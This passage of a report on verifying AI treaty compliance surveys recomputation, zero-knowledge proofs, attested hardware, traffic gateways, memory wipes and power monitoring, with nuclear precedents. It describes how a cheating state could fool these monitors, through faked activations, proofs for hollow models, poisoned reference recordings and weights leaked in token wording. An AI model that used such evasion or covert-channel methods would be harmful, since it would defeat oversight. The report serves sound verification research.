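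The test needs less text if B also records some of the values inside the network. A second version of DiFR compares compressed copies of these values and can detect 4-bit weights from two tokens. B could fool this version by writing a response with A's model, then running the finished text through its own declared model and recording the genuine values from that second run. Comparing tokens under a shared seed catches this, because B's declared model would have picked different tokens.

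State A could also use recomputation to protect its own model weights. An attacker who controls one of A's servers might smuggle out the weights by hiding them in the wording of ordinary responses. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, designed a check for this and tested it on models with 3 to 30 billion weights. The check would limit this one route for theft, but wouldn't help if someone had already taken a copy.

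### Who owns the machine that repeats the work

Both the verifier and B need to trust the machine that does the reruns. The verifier needs to know that it runs only the declared weights, because if B controlled the machine, B could also secretly store A's model on it and reproduce the false responses exactly. B needs to know that the machine won't leak B's weights, its users' prompts or the methods in B's software.

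If the verifier supplies the machine, it can be sure what the machine runs, but B has to put its secrets on a rival's hardware. If B supplies the machine, its secrets are safer, but the verifier has less reason to trust the result. Cankaya proposes doing the reruns in an air-gapped facility, which has no outside network connection. The hardware that repeats the work would be separate from small, simple devices that hash data, compare results and control what information gets out. Both sides should find it much easier to trust a simple comparison device than a rack of AI chips.

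An air gap can't stop every leak, because a computer can also send signals through channels such as its power use or the timing of its results. Cankaya has estimated elsewhere that physical isolation could limit hidden leaks to kilobits per second for less than 1 percent of a data center's cost. At one kilobit per second, stealing a model with a trillion 8-bit weights, or 8 trillion bits, would take 8 billion seconds, or about 250 years. At one megabit per second, it would take about three months, so the limit needs to be tight.

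Even a tight limit doesn't protect short secrets. A 3,000-character description of a new training method is 24,000 bits and could leak in 24 seconds. A sensitive prompt would leak even faster. Recomputation on the verifier's hardware is therefore reasonably safe for the weights, but B might still refuse it to protect its research ideas and its users.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, B can show that its declared model produced a response without letting anyone else's machine see the weights. The usual procedure, as Xia, Xu and Wang explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), involves these steps:

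1. B publishes a commitment to the weights. It has to be a kind that lets B prove facts about particular weights later, so a treaty entry would need to include it alongside the ordinary file hash.
2. Software rewrites the model's calculations as equations in whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, much as hours wrap around at twelve. It uses lookup tables for functions that are awkward to express this way.
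3. B's computers work through the calculation and keep every intermediate value.
4. They produce a proof that these values satisfy all the equations and that the weights are the committed ones. Random masking keeps the values secret.

The verifier then checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the response. The architecture is often public in these systems, so B may have to reveal the model's size and layout.

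Many systems use a technique called sumcheck to prove billions of multiplications with a file of only a few megabytes. Suppose B claims that a billion terms add up to v. Each term can be labeled with 30 binary digits, since 2^30 is about a billion. B sends a short polynomial p, where p(0) is supposed to be the sum of all terms whose label starts with 0, and p(1) the sum of those whose label starts with 1. The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = v. It then picks a random number r and asks B to justify the value p(r), which is a claim about a sum with half as many terms. After 30 such rounds, only one value is left, and B proves it using the commitment.

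If v is wrong, B has to send a false polynomial in at least one round to pass the verifier's checks. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so B goes undetected only if the verifier, choosing at random from an enormous range, happens to pick one of those points. In practice, the random numbers come from a hash of B's earlier messages, so B can produce the whole proof alone and send it as a file.

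Proofs are quick to check but slow to make. AI chips are designed for numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits and have to account for every intermediate value. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkGPT, took 147.7 seconds to prove a 64-token response. Generating the response on the same machine took less than a tenth of a second, so the proof took about 1,560 times as long.

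### FlashProve

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented FlashProve, a prototype that works on a far larger model. Its developers, who come from Anthropic and several universities and companies, suggest that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, writes that a regulator could also use them to check that a company serves only approved models.

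The developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and then covers roughly 16 million requests, after which a single H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second. It also reports that the proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 20 seconds to check on an ordinary processor.

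Proving used about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, or about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites a range of 71 to 93 times from FlashProve's technical report. An analyst testing tiny models and short inputs had measured an overhead of more than a million times in July 2026. The gap shows how much the overhead depends on the system, but it doesn't measure four months of progress because that test used different software and models.

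Proving every response would be impractical because each proof takes 94 times as much computing as inference. As with recomputation, B can instead commit to its records first and then prove only the ones the verifier picks. Proving 0.1 percent of responses would add about 9 percent to B's computing. A service with ten million responses a day, each about 1,000 tokens long, would need 10,000 proofs a day, which two H100s could produce if the model were Llama 4 Maverick.

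The overhead determines how much cheating a given amount of computing for proofs can detect. Suppose B sets aside computing for proofs equal to 1 percent of what it uses for inference. If proving a response takes 94 times as much computing as generating it, B can prove one response in 9,400, and the chance of detection reaches 95 percent after about 28,000 false responses. If it takes a million times as much, B can prove only one in 100 million and could produce about 300 million false responses before the chance of detection reached 95 percent. Sampling makes proofs feasible even at very high overhead, but they only become useful against cheating of moderate size when the overhead is closer to FlashProve's.

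FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, far fewer than an AI agent uses in a long task. Its developers proved the protocol sound in Lean, a proof-checking language, and also used Lean to write a slow reference verifier. But Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. Under a treaty, someone would need to check this, since a subtle mismatch might let a false proof through.

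Song's more basic objection is that FlashProve and similar systems prove the output of a whole-number version of the model, whereas companies normally run models with rounded decimals. The two versions can produce different tokens in long responses or when two tokens have almost equal totals, in which case an honest provider can't prove the response it gave. B could avoid this by serving the whole-number version to everyone, though it might not want to rebuild its service around the proof.

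### Proving less to save time

Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, does not change the normal service. It records the calculation and proves a random sample of its pieces, allowing a small rounding error in each. If a share σ of the work is bad, checking k samples will catch it with probability 1 − (1 − σ)^k. This is the earlier formula, but here the k samples come from within a single response.

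The default setting tolerates bad work up to σ = 0.5. If a response exceeds that limit, each sample has at least an even chance of catching it. Song uses 105 samples for each of three kinds of check because B makes the proofs on its own computers and could secretly retry until the samples happened to miss the bad work. The design allows for 2^64 such attempts.

A tolerance of one-half would be far too loose for a treaty, because B could replace almost half the tokens in every response and still pass. It may suit customers who worry about a supplier swapping in a cheaper model. Lowering the tolerance to 10 percent raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the computation needed for proving by a factor of about 6.6. The system is also at an early stage. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on one graphics chip.

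Some methods that need less computation give up secrecy. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to all the values inside the network, and the verifier follows a few random paths back from the output to the input, checking the arithmetic. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes and worked in tests on Llama-2-7B, but it gives only statistical evidence and reveals some of the model's values. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves randomly chosen layers and has worked on a model with 70 billion weights, though in only one run, and Song notes that its prototype doesn't keep the model secret. *Sable* (2026) reproduces every rounding step exactly and, for some models, needs about as much computation as FlashProve, but it doesn't hide the weights yet either. B is unlikely to accept any of these methods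 for its best model until they keep it secret.

Even a perfect proof doesn't show how much computing a model did. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) found in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a provider with secret weights can produce valid proofs for a large declared model while doing only the computing of a much smaller one. The proofs are sound, since the committed weights do produce that output. But inspectors who used the declared size to estimate how busy B's chips were would overestimate it, and B could use the spare chip time for something else. Inspectors should therefore test what a declared model can do and separately measure how much computing B's chips do.

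### Attested hardware

The attestation that custody manifests use to release a key could also show inspectors what B's chips are running. The chip maker builds a secret signing key into each chip and vouches for the matching public key, so the chip's signatures count as evidence. The chip signs hashes of its software together with the verifier's one-time challenge, so B can't reuse an old attestation.

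The verifier then has to decide whether the hashes are acceptable. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how auditors compare them with fingerprints of published source code and use public logs to check later what ran on a given day. Identifying the software isn't enough to identify the model, because B could load A's model into legitimate software. To prevent this, the approved software must also hash the weights, refuse any unlisted file and sign each response.

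Companies are already adopting this technology, mostly to protect their customers' data. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes servers that must be verified as trustworthy before they can read encrypted prompts, and cites the security of model weights as another reason to use them. Miller reports that OpenAI was testing a similar service in November 2026. Attestation adds far less computation than cryptographic proofs do and can cover every response, so inspectors wouldn't have to rely on a sample.

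A cloud customer uses attestation to guard against hackers or a dishonest employee, who may have little chance to take a server apart. Under a treaty, attestation would have to guard against State B itself, which owns the building, employs the guards and can spend years studying its own chips in a laboratory. FAR.AI, a research organization that co-hosted a May 2026 workshop on verification, warns in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) that today's systems typically give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks.

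If B extracted a chip's signing key, it could sign a statement that the chip was running the declared model when it was running A's. The signature would be valid, so the verifier couldn't detect the false claim from the statement alone. Sealed enclosures that record tampering would make this riskier for B. Inspectors could also keep a list of every chip's key and location, which would stop B from using one stolen key for a whole data center. FAR.AI concludes that signed statements from inside an adversary's data center are probably not enough on their own, and that inspectors should also measure activity from outside. Rival states also distrust each other's chip makers, which remains a problem.

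Most current systems also can't handle frontier models with several terabytes of weights, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by using protected hardware only for the checking. Its system, AFTune, divides a model into blocks of layers. While the model runs on ordinary chips, the provider saves the values that pass between blocks and gives the client their hashes. Later, the client picks a block to check. A protected processor at the provider's site loads that block's weights, repeats its part of the calculation and compares the results, allowing for rounding. The client learns only whether the block passed.

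AFTune combines attestation with recomputation while keeping the weights at the provider's site. Its security depends on nobody breaking the protected processor, so it wouldn't solve the problem of B attacking its own hardware. It would reduce the problem, though, because inspectors could put a few checking machines in sealed rooms under joint guard, which is much easier than guarding every AI chip in the building.

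For an agreement in the next few years, recomputation in a sealed facility looks like the best choice because it costs little and doesn't depend on the honesty of B's chips. Cankaya also ranks it first, with zero-knowledge proofs as a second option in case they mature. FlashProve has brought proofs closer to maturity, and they would already be worth considering for parties that refuse to let a rival's machine see their prompts. Attestation is best used as an additional layer.

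| Method | Trust needed | Cost | Secrecy | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Both sides must trust the machine that repeats the work, or the devices that control it | Low with sampling, plus an isolated facility | Protects the weights if leaks are slow enough; short secrets and prompts remain at risk | Tests on models of up to 30 billion weights; the treaty facility is still a proposal |
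| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics and the software that checks the proofs | About 70 to 95 times inference for each response proved with FlashProve; about 9 percent extra computing if B proves 0.1 percent of responses | Hides the weights, though often not the architecture | Prototype for a 400-billion-weight model, limited to 1,024 tokens per request |
| Attested hardware | The chip maker, the approved software and the physical security of the chips | Low in computing; guards and sealed enclosures cost extra | Good while the hardware is intact | In commercial use, but unsuited to the largest models and weak against an owner who attacks the chips |

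## Checking that declared data centers run nothing else

Suppose State B serves its customers with the modest model it declared and passes every spot check, but also runs the model it copied from State A on a few racks in the same building. Sampling B's records won't reveal this, because B keeps no records of the hidden work. Inspectors therefore need evidence about everything the building's chips do.

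Most research on this problem tries to rule out secret training, but inspectors might also want to know which model is running. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, lists two separate claims that a verifier might check. One is that certain chips do only inference and no training, and the other is that they run one specific model, which has passed certain tests. If B runs A's stolen model on hidden racks, even a check that perfectly separates training from inference would raise no alarm, because the racks do only inference. Only a check that can tell one model from another would expose the stolen model.

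### Adding up the work

Compute accounting compares the work B declares with the work its chips could have done. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes it roughly like this:

1. Inspectors rerun a sample of the declared requests and record how much chip time each one takes.
2. They scale this up to cover all the declared requests.
3. They work out how much chip time B had, from the number and type of its chips.
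4. They subtract one from the other. B could have used whatever is left for something else.

The method's margins of error limit how much hidden work it can rule out. Suppose B has 100,000 chips, which provide 2.4 million chip-hours a day. Based on the sample, the declared requests took about 2.2 million chip-hours, give or take 5 percent, and B attributes the rest to idle time and faults. The declared work may have taken only 2.09 million chip-hours. That would leave up to 310,000 for hidden work, as much as about 12,900 chips could do running all day.

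The essay sets a target of accounting for more than 95 percent of the computation, because a cheating state might already have about 5 percent of its chips at secret sites and would gain little by hiding a similar amount at declared ones. That may be good enough for a rule about training, but 5 percent of B's chips is 5,000, far more than B needs to run a stolen model. A's model takes up two terabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips has about 13.5 terabytes of fast memory, according to Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* (2026), so 11 chips could hold the weights. Even if B set aside another two terabytes per copy for work in progress, 5,000 chips could run more than 200 copies.

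Counting memory would work better against theft than counting chip time, because a loaded model takes up the same space however little B uses it. On a single rack, A's model would fill about 15 percent of the fast memory, so a count accurate to 5 percent would show that something was stored there. B could make the model harder to detect by compressing the weights or spreading them over several racks. According to the essay, such a "proof of memory" is probably practical, but its author had not seen anyone demonstrate a robust version.

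Inspectors could also meter B's electricity, since a meter on the supply cable doesn't depend on B's chips or software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much computing B could hide from a perfect meter. They describe a chip's power as

P = r × F + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each one takes, and P₀ covers cooling, idling and other overhead. Inspectors can measure only P, while B can change r, for instance by using a different number format or a lower voltage. B could therefore do its declared work with less energy than an honest operator might have used, and spend the difference on hidden work.

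Two things limit how much B can hide: energy and time. As shares of the chip's capacity in the declared number format, the limits are

energy: h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + ΔE / (r_hidden × C)

time: γ × (1 − h)

and the smaller one applies. Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation could plausibly take, and r_hidden is the least that a hidden one could take. ΔE is the uncertainty about overhead energy, C is the chip's capacity in operations, and γ is how many times faster the hidden work's number format runs. If the declared work takes half the chip's time and the hidden work uses a format that is twice as fast, the time limit is 2 × 0.5 = 1. B could then hide as many operations as the chip could have done in the declared format all day.

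Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy figures on Nvidia A100 chips and got a worst case of 1.16. That may overstate the problem, because it assumes B can get the best value for every quantity at once. However, a real schedule designed to match the expected energy still hid at least 0.41. The figure fell to 0.059 under the tightest restrictions they considered, which include rerunning the declared work at the settings inspectors had observed. On 100,000 chips, 0.059 is still the full output of 5,900 chips. Total energy and total chip time also can't show whether the hidden work was training or inference, or which model it involved.

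### Recording all the traffic

Hidden work is of limited use to B if the results can't leave the building. The June 2026 paper *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a gateway on every data connection between a cluster and the outside world. In the gateway, a filter called an active warden overwrites the parts of each packet's header that could carry a secret message. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because B could otherwise encode a message in the gaps between them. A second device hashes the contents and sends the verifier only the hashes. B stores the data and, as with recomputation, must supply it for checking when the verifier picks a hash.

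The two sides don't have to trust the same chip. Simple glass splitters copy the light in the optical fibers, so B can confirm that the verifier receives correct hashes and nothing else. The verifier can check B's devices in the same way. The warden fills some header fields with random numbers, and if one side chose those numbers alone, it could hide messages in them. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the warden combines the two.

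According to the paper, a demonstration device should cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and the parts should cost less than the labor. Similar filters already run at 100 gigabits per second, but nobody has built the full device.

Such a gateway monitors the connection to the outside, so it doesn't directly detect work that stays inside the cluster. B could also hide a message in the wording of its declared model's answers, since a rerun has to tolerate small rounding differences. The paper puts this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. B could instead send out more than two million tokens of the stolen model's output every second, since a token carries at most about 17 bits. This is a worst case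 in which B controls every answer. Software that always rounds the same way could reduce the leak to near zero.

Faked hardware faults are a much smaller problem. A cluster of that size would have about 96 genuine failures a day, and B could encode up to 13 bits in the point at which each response breaks off. That comes to roughly a kilobit a day, or a few dozen words. The gateway also can't stop messages hidden in incoming prompts and images. The design fails if B has another way to send data out, such as a hidden radio.

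If B brings A's model in through the gateway, the hashes will cover two terabytes of incoming data, and B will have to explain that data if the verifier asks. B could avoid this by loading the model before anyone installed the gateway, or by carrying it in on a drive. Guards would have to prevent the latter.

A gateway only provides a fixed record of the traffic. To identify the model, inspectors also have to recompute a sample of the outputs. Cankaya proposes putting taps around groups of a few hundred chips and requiring B to explain nearly everything that comes out of a group from what went in. B would list which hashes belong to which requests and files. If B used A's model to answer a request, it would still have to label the traffic, and rerunning the request with the declared weights would give a different result. This could expose the stolen model even if A hadn't noticed the theft.

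However, much of the traffic, such as staff logins, file transfers and messages that schedule work, is unrelated to prompts and answers, and Cankaya leaves open how much of it B could make reproducible. B could hide an unlisted model's output in any traffic that the rule exempts. Practical tests have started. Amodo Design is building a pilot that combines taps with the DiFR test on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including failures.

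### Limits on data flow

Inspectors could also restrict how much data moves, without looking at its content. When many racks train one model, they constantly exchange updates to its weights. A rack that only serves a model receives prompts and sends answers, which are tiny by comparison. Using 2025 figures for Google's token traffic and number of chips, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that a rack of 100 chips needs only about 20 kilobytes of incoming text per second.

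Suppose inspectors remove the fast cables between racks and limit each rack to 10 MB a second. An update to a model with a trillion weights, at 8 bits per weight, is one terabyte and would take 100,000 seconds to send, or a little over a day. Training takes at least thousands of updates, one after another, and sending just a thousand would take more than three years.

But developers have found ways to train with much less communication. In Google's DiLoCo method, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally merges it with the others. The essay reports that this can make exchanges about 2,000 times less frequent with little loss of quality, and that compression can make each exchange about 100 times smaller. Suppose B could achieve both reductions in full, and that one training step takes ten seconds. Each rack would train alone for five and a half hours, then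 spend 17 minutes sending its compressed update. The limit would slow training by only about 5 percent. Nobody has shown that this works for a frontier model, though the essay calls it plausible.

In response, Lucid Computing proposes restricting memory as well. Its design divides a data center into pods, each just large enough to serve the largest current models. Lucid estimates that these have about six trillion weights, which fit on one rack of 72 chips. DiLoCo usually needs every group of chips to hold a full copy of the model, along with extra values used in training. For a model ten times larger than today's largest, each group would need at least 480 TB, or the fast memory of 36 racks. The pods would therefore have to split the model and constantly exchange intermediate results, so merging less often would no longer help much.

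A router in Lucid's design also sends each request to a random pod. With 100 or more pods, a message meant for a particular pod would reach it at most 1% of the time. Lucid estimates that, with a limit of 125 MB a second per pod, training the larger model would take at least 350 times as many chip-hours as usual, and probably 1,000 to 10,000 times. An AI research tool produced the analysis behind these figures, and Lucid has not yet built the system or let anyone attack it. Raising the limit tenfold would also make the slowdown ten times smaller.

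The reply is convincing for models much larger than today's, but less so for smaller ones. By Lucid's own figures, training takes at least eight bytes of memory per weight, so a model the size of A's would need about 8 TB. That fits on one rack, so the low-communication objection still holds for a model of this size.

Reinforcement learning is another way around the limits. A model attempts tasks, and training then makes the successful attempts more likely. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which are inference. The essay suggests that a developer could generate attempts at its declared sites, smuggle out the best 1 percent and train on them with a small number of hidden chips.

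If B just runs A's model, limits on data flow have almost no effect, because the model sends and receives ordinary amounts of text. A pod built for a large declared model can also hold a stolen one. Loading its two terabytes at 10 MB a second would take a little over two days, but B would only have to do it once.

### Memory wipes

If inspectors regularly made B erase its machines, B would have to load the model again after each wipe. It could reload models from the permitted list over a fast connection, but everything else would have to come in through the slow one. At 10 MB a second, a rack can receive 864 GB a day, so with daily wipes A's two-terabyte model would never finish loading onto one rack. B could cut the loading time to about 14 hours by compressing the weights to 4 bits, so the limit would have to be lower or the wipes more frequent. At 100 KB a second, a rack could receive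 less than 9 GB a day.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* tests a way to prove that B has erased everything. B fills all its memory with random-looking data, and the verifier asks for the contents of random locations. If B answers correctly, it must have stored the new data, which leaves no room for the old. B could otherwise cheat by keeping its model and recalculating each piece of data when asked, so every piece is a hash that depends on a long chain of earlier ones. B has one millisecond to answer, in which the processor in Amodo's test could compute about 40,900 hashes, but recreating a missing piece would take at least 65,536.

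Amodo estimates that wiping one tray of a GB200 rack would take about 43 minutes without its disks and more than 24 hours with them. The longer figure is a projection from a single one-terabyte drive, which started at its advertised speed but averaged only 160 MiB a second overall. At that rate, wiping the 15 TB of storage in a GB200 system would take about a day. B has to erase everything at the same time, because otherwise it could move a model from one disk to another ahead of the wipe.

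It isn't clear how much data would survive a wipe. Amodo expects that using a minimal operating system would get the unwiped memory below 1 GiB, which is too little to hold A's model. But by one reading of Amodo's estimates, a full rack could keep more than 100 TB, enough for 50 copies of the model, because B could reprogram the drives to use spare capacity that computers can't normally reach.

The most promising fix is to keep disks out of the racks that run models. A wipe would then take 43 minutes, or about 3 percent of a day. Amodo is also looking at writing to several disks at once and erasing only part of a system each time. These changes might make daily wipes practical. However, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls for wipes every few minutes to stop secret training, and wiping that often looks much harder.

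Unlike most measures, wipes work against a stolen model even if nobody has identified it or knows about the theft, because they remove every file that isn't on the permitted list. But the erased file leaves no trace, so inspectors wouldn't learn that B had the model.

### Compartmentalization

Another way to rule out training is to check that a data center's work divides into small, separate jobs. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) calls such work compartmentalized. B first commits to a fixed set of weights and software, then has to show that it can reproduce each output from those files, a small input and a limited amount of computing.

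Inference passes easily, because even a prompt of a million tokens takes up only about 2 MB. Training on a trillion tokens fails, because it would need a million times as much input. B might try to disguise the training by splitting it into small steps, each within the limit. But every step starts from the weights that the previous one produced, and those aren't in the fixed files, so B would have to supply them as input. For a model with a trillion weights, the weights and the other values used in training take up at least 8 TB, four million times the size of the million-token prompt.

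B can run the test on its own machines and keep its prompts and methods private, because the verifier only needs to check hashes, sizes and amounts of computing. Reuter and colleagues argue that no frontier training run could pass the test, even with algorithms designed to beat it.

This separates training from inference, probably better than a simple limit on data flow does. But A's model would pass as easily as B's own, since running it is also a series of small jobs. To catch B, inspectors would also need a rule that the hash of the fixed weights must match an entry on B's permitted list. B would then have to declare the stolen model and lie about its origin.

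### Measuring the current

The electrical current a chip draws changes from moment to moment with the work it is doing, and these patterns carry more information than total energy use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether an outside sensor could use them to find undeclared work. The experiment used one H200 chip and a small language model with 168 million weights. A probe on the chip's supply cable took almost 200,000 readings a second over a total of 23.4 hours.

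Earlier studies trained software on examples of both training and inference, and it sometimes failed when an operator disguised training in a new way. Kimpson's software learns only from declared work (here, generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle) and flags anything different. It divides the recording into five-second windows, calculates 25 features of each window, and uses them to score how much the window differs from declared work. The threshold for flagging a window is set so that 5 percent of the windows in a second set of declared recordings exceed it.

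Kimpson then trained models on the chip, both openly and with five disguises. The disguised training alternated with inference, ran alongside it as a second process, varied the timing of its steps, padded its steps, or ran under a lower power limit. The software flagged every window in which training ran alongside inference, and at least 99.9 percent of windows for each of the other four disguises.

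It also worked as a continuous monitor, raising an alarm when it flagged three out of five consecutive windows. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 complete episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among periods of inference. The monitor detected all 188, typically within three seconds, though this count includes 47 that began when an alarm was already on. In 8.8 hours of declared work, it raised one false alarm, while the chip was idle.

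These results depend on an honest and complete set of reference recordings. Kimpson tried several faulty ones:

| Reference recordings | Effect on detection | Warning signs on declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Found all 188 episodes | One false alarm |
| Text generation only | Still flagged training | In alarm for 99.97 percent of idle time |
| Software learned text generation only; idle recordings helped set the threshold | Missed all 188 episodes | None |
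| 18 windows of training added to the 340 that set the threshold | Missed the hardest run, in which training and inference competed freely for the chip | None |

The last two cases are dangerous because the monitor appears to be working well. In the third, the idle recordings scored so high that they pushed the threshold above the scores for training. Inspectors could discover this by running known training on the chip, because the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17 percent of such windows, while a good one flagged them all. But this test wouldn't expose the fourth case, in which the monitor still caught ordinary training and missed only the well-hidden kind. B would have needed to slip in only about a minute and a half of training while the inspectors were recording.

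Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings closely and spread them over several days. In a rougher test, software trained on a few minutes of one session flagged 29 percent of honest text generation on other days.

Kimpson's experiment is good evidence that the method can separate training from declared inference on one chip. The monitor is supposed to flag anything B hasn't declared, which would include a stolen model. But the experiment provides no evidence that the method can identify a model, because Kimpson used only one and didn't test whether running a different model would change the current enough to notice. If A's model and B's declared model had a similar size and layout, the chip would do much the same operations in the same order, and the two current patterns might be very hard to tell apart.

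### Scaling up the alarms

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good result for a single chip. But if 100,000 chips each had that rate independently, they would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. If an agency had 280 inspectors, as many as the IAEA had in 2021, each would have to handle about 40 false alarms an hour, even if they all worked around the clock.

The false-alarm rate for a busy data center could be much higher or lower, because only about half an hour of the 8.8 hours was text generation and the rest was idle time. There were no false alarms during text generation, but with so little data, the rate could be as high as 6.3 an hour for each chip, or 630,000 an hour across the site.

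A single alarm also proves little, because it shows only that the current didn't match the declared work, not that the chip was training a model. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time while the chip ran calculations unrelated to AI. It also flagged a training run that discarded every update and so left the model unchanged. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which prompts questions but may have an innocent explanation.

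Inspectors could cut false alarms by responding only when several neighboring chips trigger alarms at once. A's model needs at least 11 GB200 chips to hold its weights at full size, so running it should affect a whole group of chips. False alarms would almost never occur on 11 particular chips at once if they were independent, but chips that share a job also share its software updates and changes in demand, which could trigger false alarms on many chips at once. Kimpson recorded only one chip, so it isn't yet known how often that would happen.

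## Models kept or run outside declared data centers

Sensors, taps and memory wipes only cover chips that State B has declared. B could keep its copy of State A's model on a drive in an office safe, or run it on chips it never reported, and checks inside its declared data centers would find nothing wrong. Inspectors therefore need reason to believe that B's declaration is complete. They have almost no way to establish this for stored files and can get much closer for chips, but the chips they are likely to miss could still run thousands of copies of a stolen model.

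### A trillion weights on a memory card

Many models work almost as well with 8 bits (one byte) per weight, and in that form A's trillion weights take up one terabyte. Shops have sold memory cards of that capacity, each about the size of a fingernail, since 2019. A drive that writes a gigabyte per second can copy the file in about 17 minutes. Every copy is identical to the original, so if B keeps one in each of ten cities and inspectors seize nine, the inspectors will have proof of cheating but B will still have the model.

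This is why Baker and colleagues account for chips, which are both specialized and bulky, instead of data or algorithms. Specialization limits how much unrelated activity inspectors have to look at. Algorithms are relatively specialized too, but they take up almost no space, as do finished weights. Hardly anyone has another use for A's weights, but they are small enough to be stored almost anywhere, so a search would have to include hospital archives, bank servers and many phones.

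Small-scale use is also hard to detect, because verification methods often rely on random samples and approximate measurements, which may not distinguish a small violation from noise. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification and think only two might catch a frontier model running on a small scale: security features built into the chips, and taps on the connections between chips. These layers could, for example, help confirm that every copy of a model stays encrypted and that only monitored chips can decrypt it. But B's stolen copy is already unencrypted, and B's hidden chips have neither the features nor the taps.

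### Uranium and smallpox

Nuclear inspectors have worked on completeness for decades. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons have to declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, as Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes the paperwork. Each facility gives the IAEA an itemized list of its material, with the type, quantity, form and location, and the agency uses the lists to work out a material balance. The central calculation is a subtraction:

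material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of enriched uranium, receives 50, ships 40 and ends with 107, it has to explain a gap of three kilograms. The material might be stuck in the pipes, the scales might be slightly off, or someone might have taken it.

The same subtraction does not reveal that B's hackers copied A's model in June. A starts the year with one copy, records no additions or removals, and ends with one copy, so the balance is zero.

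Production records also help inspectors check whether a declaration is complete, as they did in South Africa. The country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material that autumn, but didn't disclose that it had built and dismantled six nuclear bombs. To judge whether the declaration included all the weapons-grade uranium the country had ever made, inspectors used years of operating records from its enrichment plant to estimate how much the plant could have produced. Early calculations left some uranium unexplained. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the bomb program, which gave inspectors access to more records and to former staff. Later that year the IAEA concluded that the declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have made.

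Training records could be used in a similar way for AI. If a state's chips logged a run of 10^26 operations, the run should have produced a model, and a declaration that omits it is incomplete. Inspectors could use these records to check whether B has listed the large models it trained on declared chips. They couldn't use this method for models that B copied, because copying a model involves no training.

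Iraq is the standard example of a state that made incomplete declarations. It had long been a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly checked the uranium it declared while it secretly built a large enrichment program. Inspectors uncovered the program only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave them much greater powers. Iraq's first declarations after the war still didn't mention it. A defector described the equipment, and inspectors photographed trucks carrying it away. More records emerged in 1995, after Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programs, fled to Jordan.

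Inspectors had missed Iraq's weapons program because the older system focused on declared sites. Baker reports that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites, although every weapons program it missed this way came to light or ended before it produced a bomb. After the Iraq case, governments agreed on stronger rules that make it much easier to inspect an undeclared site, often after a tip from a national intelligence agency. Baker's 2023 review found no known major failure of the strengthened system.

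Smallpox is a less encouraging precedent. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Russia, may now keep the virus. WHO teams inspect both. In July 2014, a government scientist clearing out a cold room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health found vials from the 1950s. Six of them contained smallpox, and the virus in two of those could still grow. As far as anyone knows, the US had lost track of them. The Soviet Union had hidden its supply on purpose. Ken Alibek, a senior official in its biological weapons program who left for the US in 1992, described a secret stock of smallpox intended for war.

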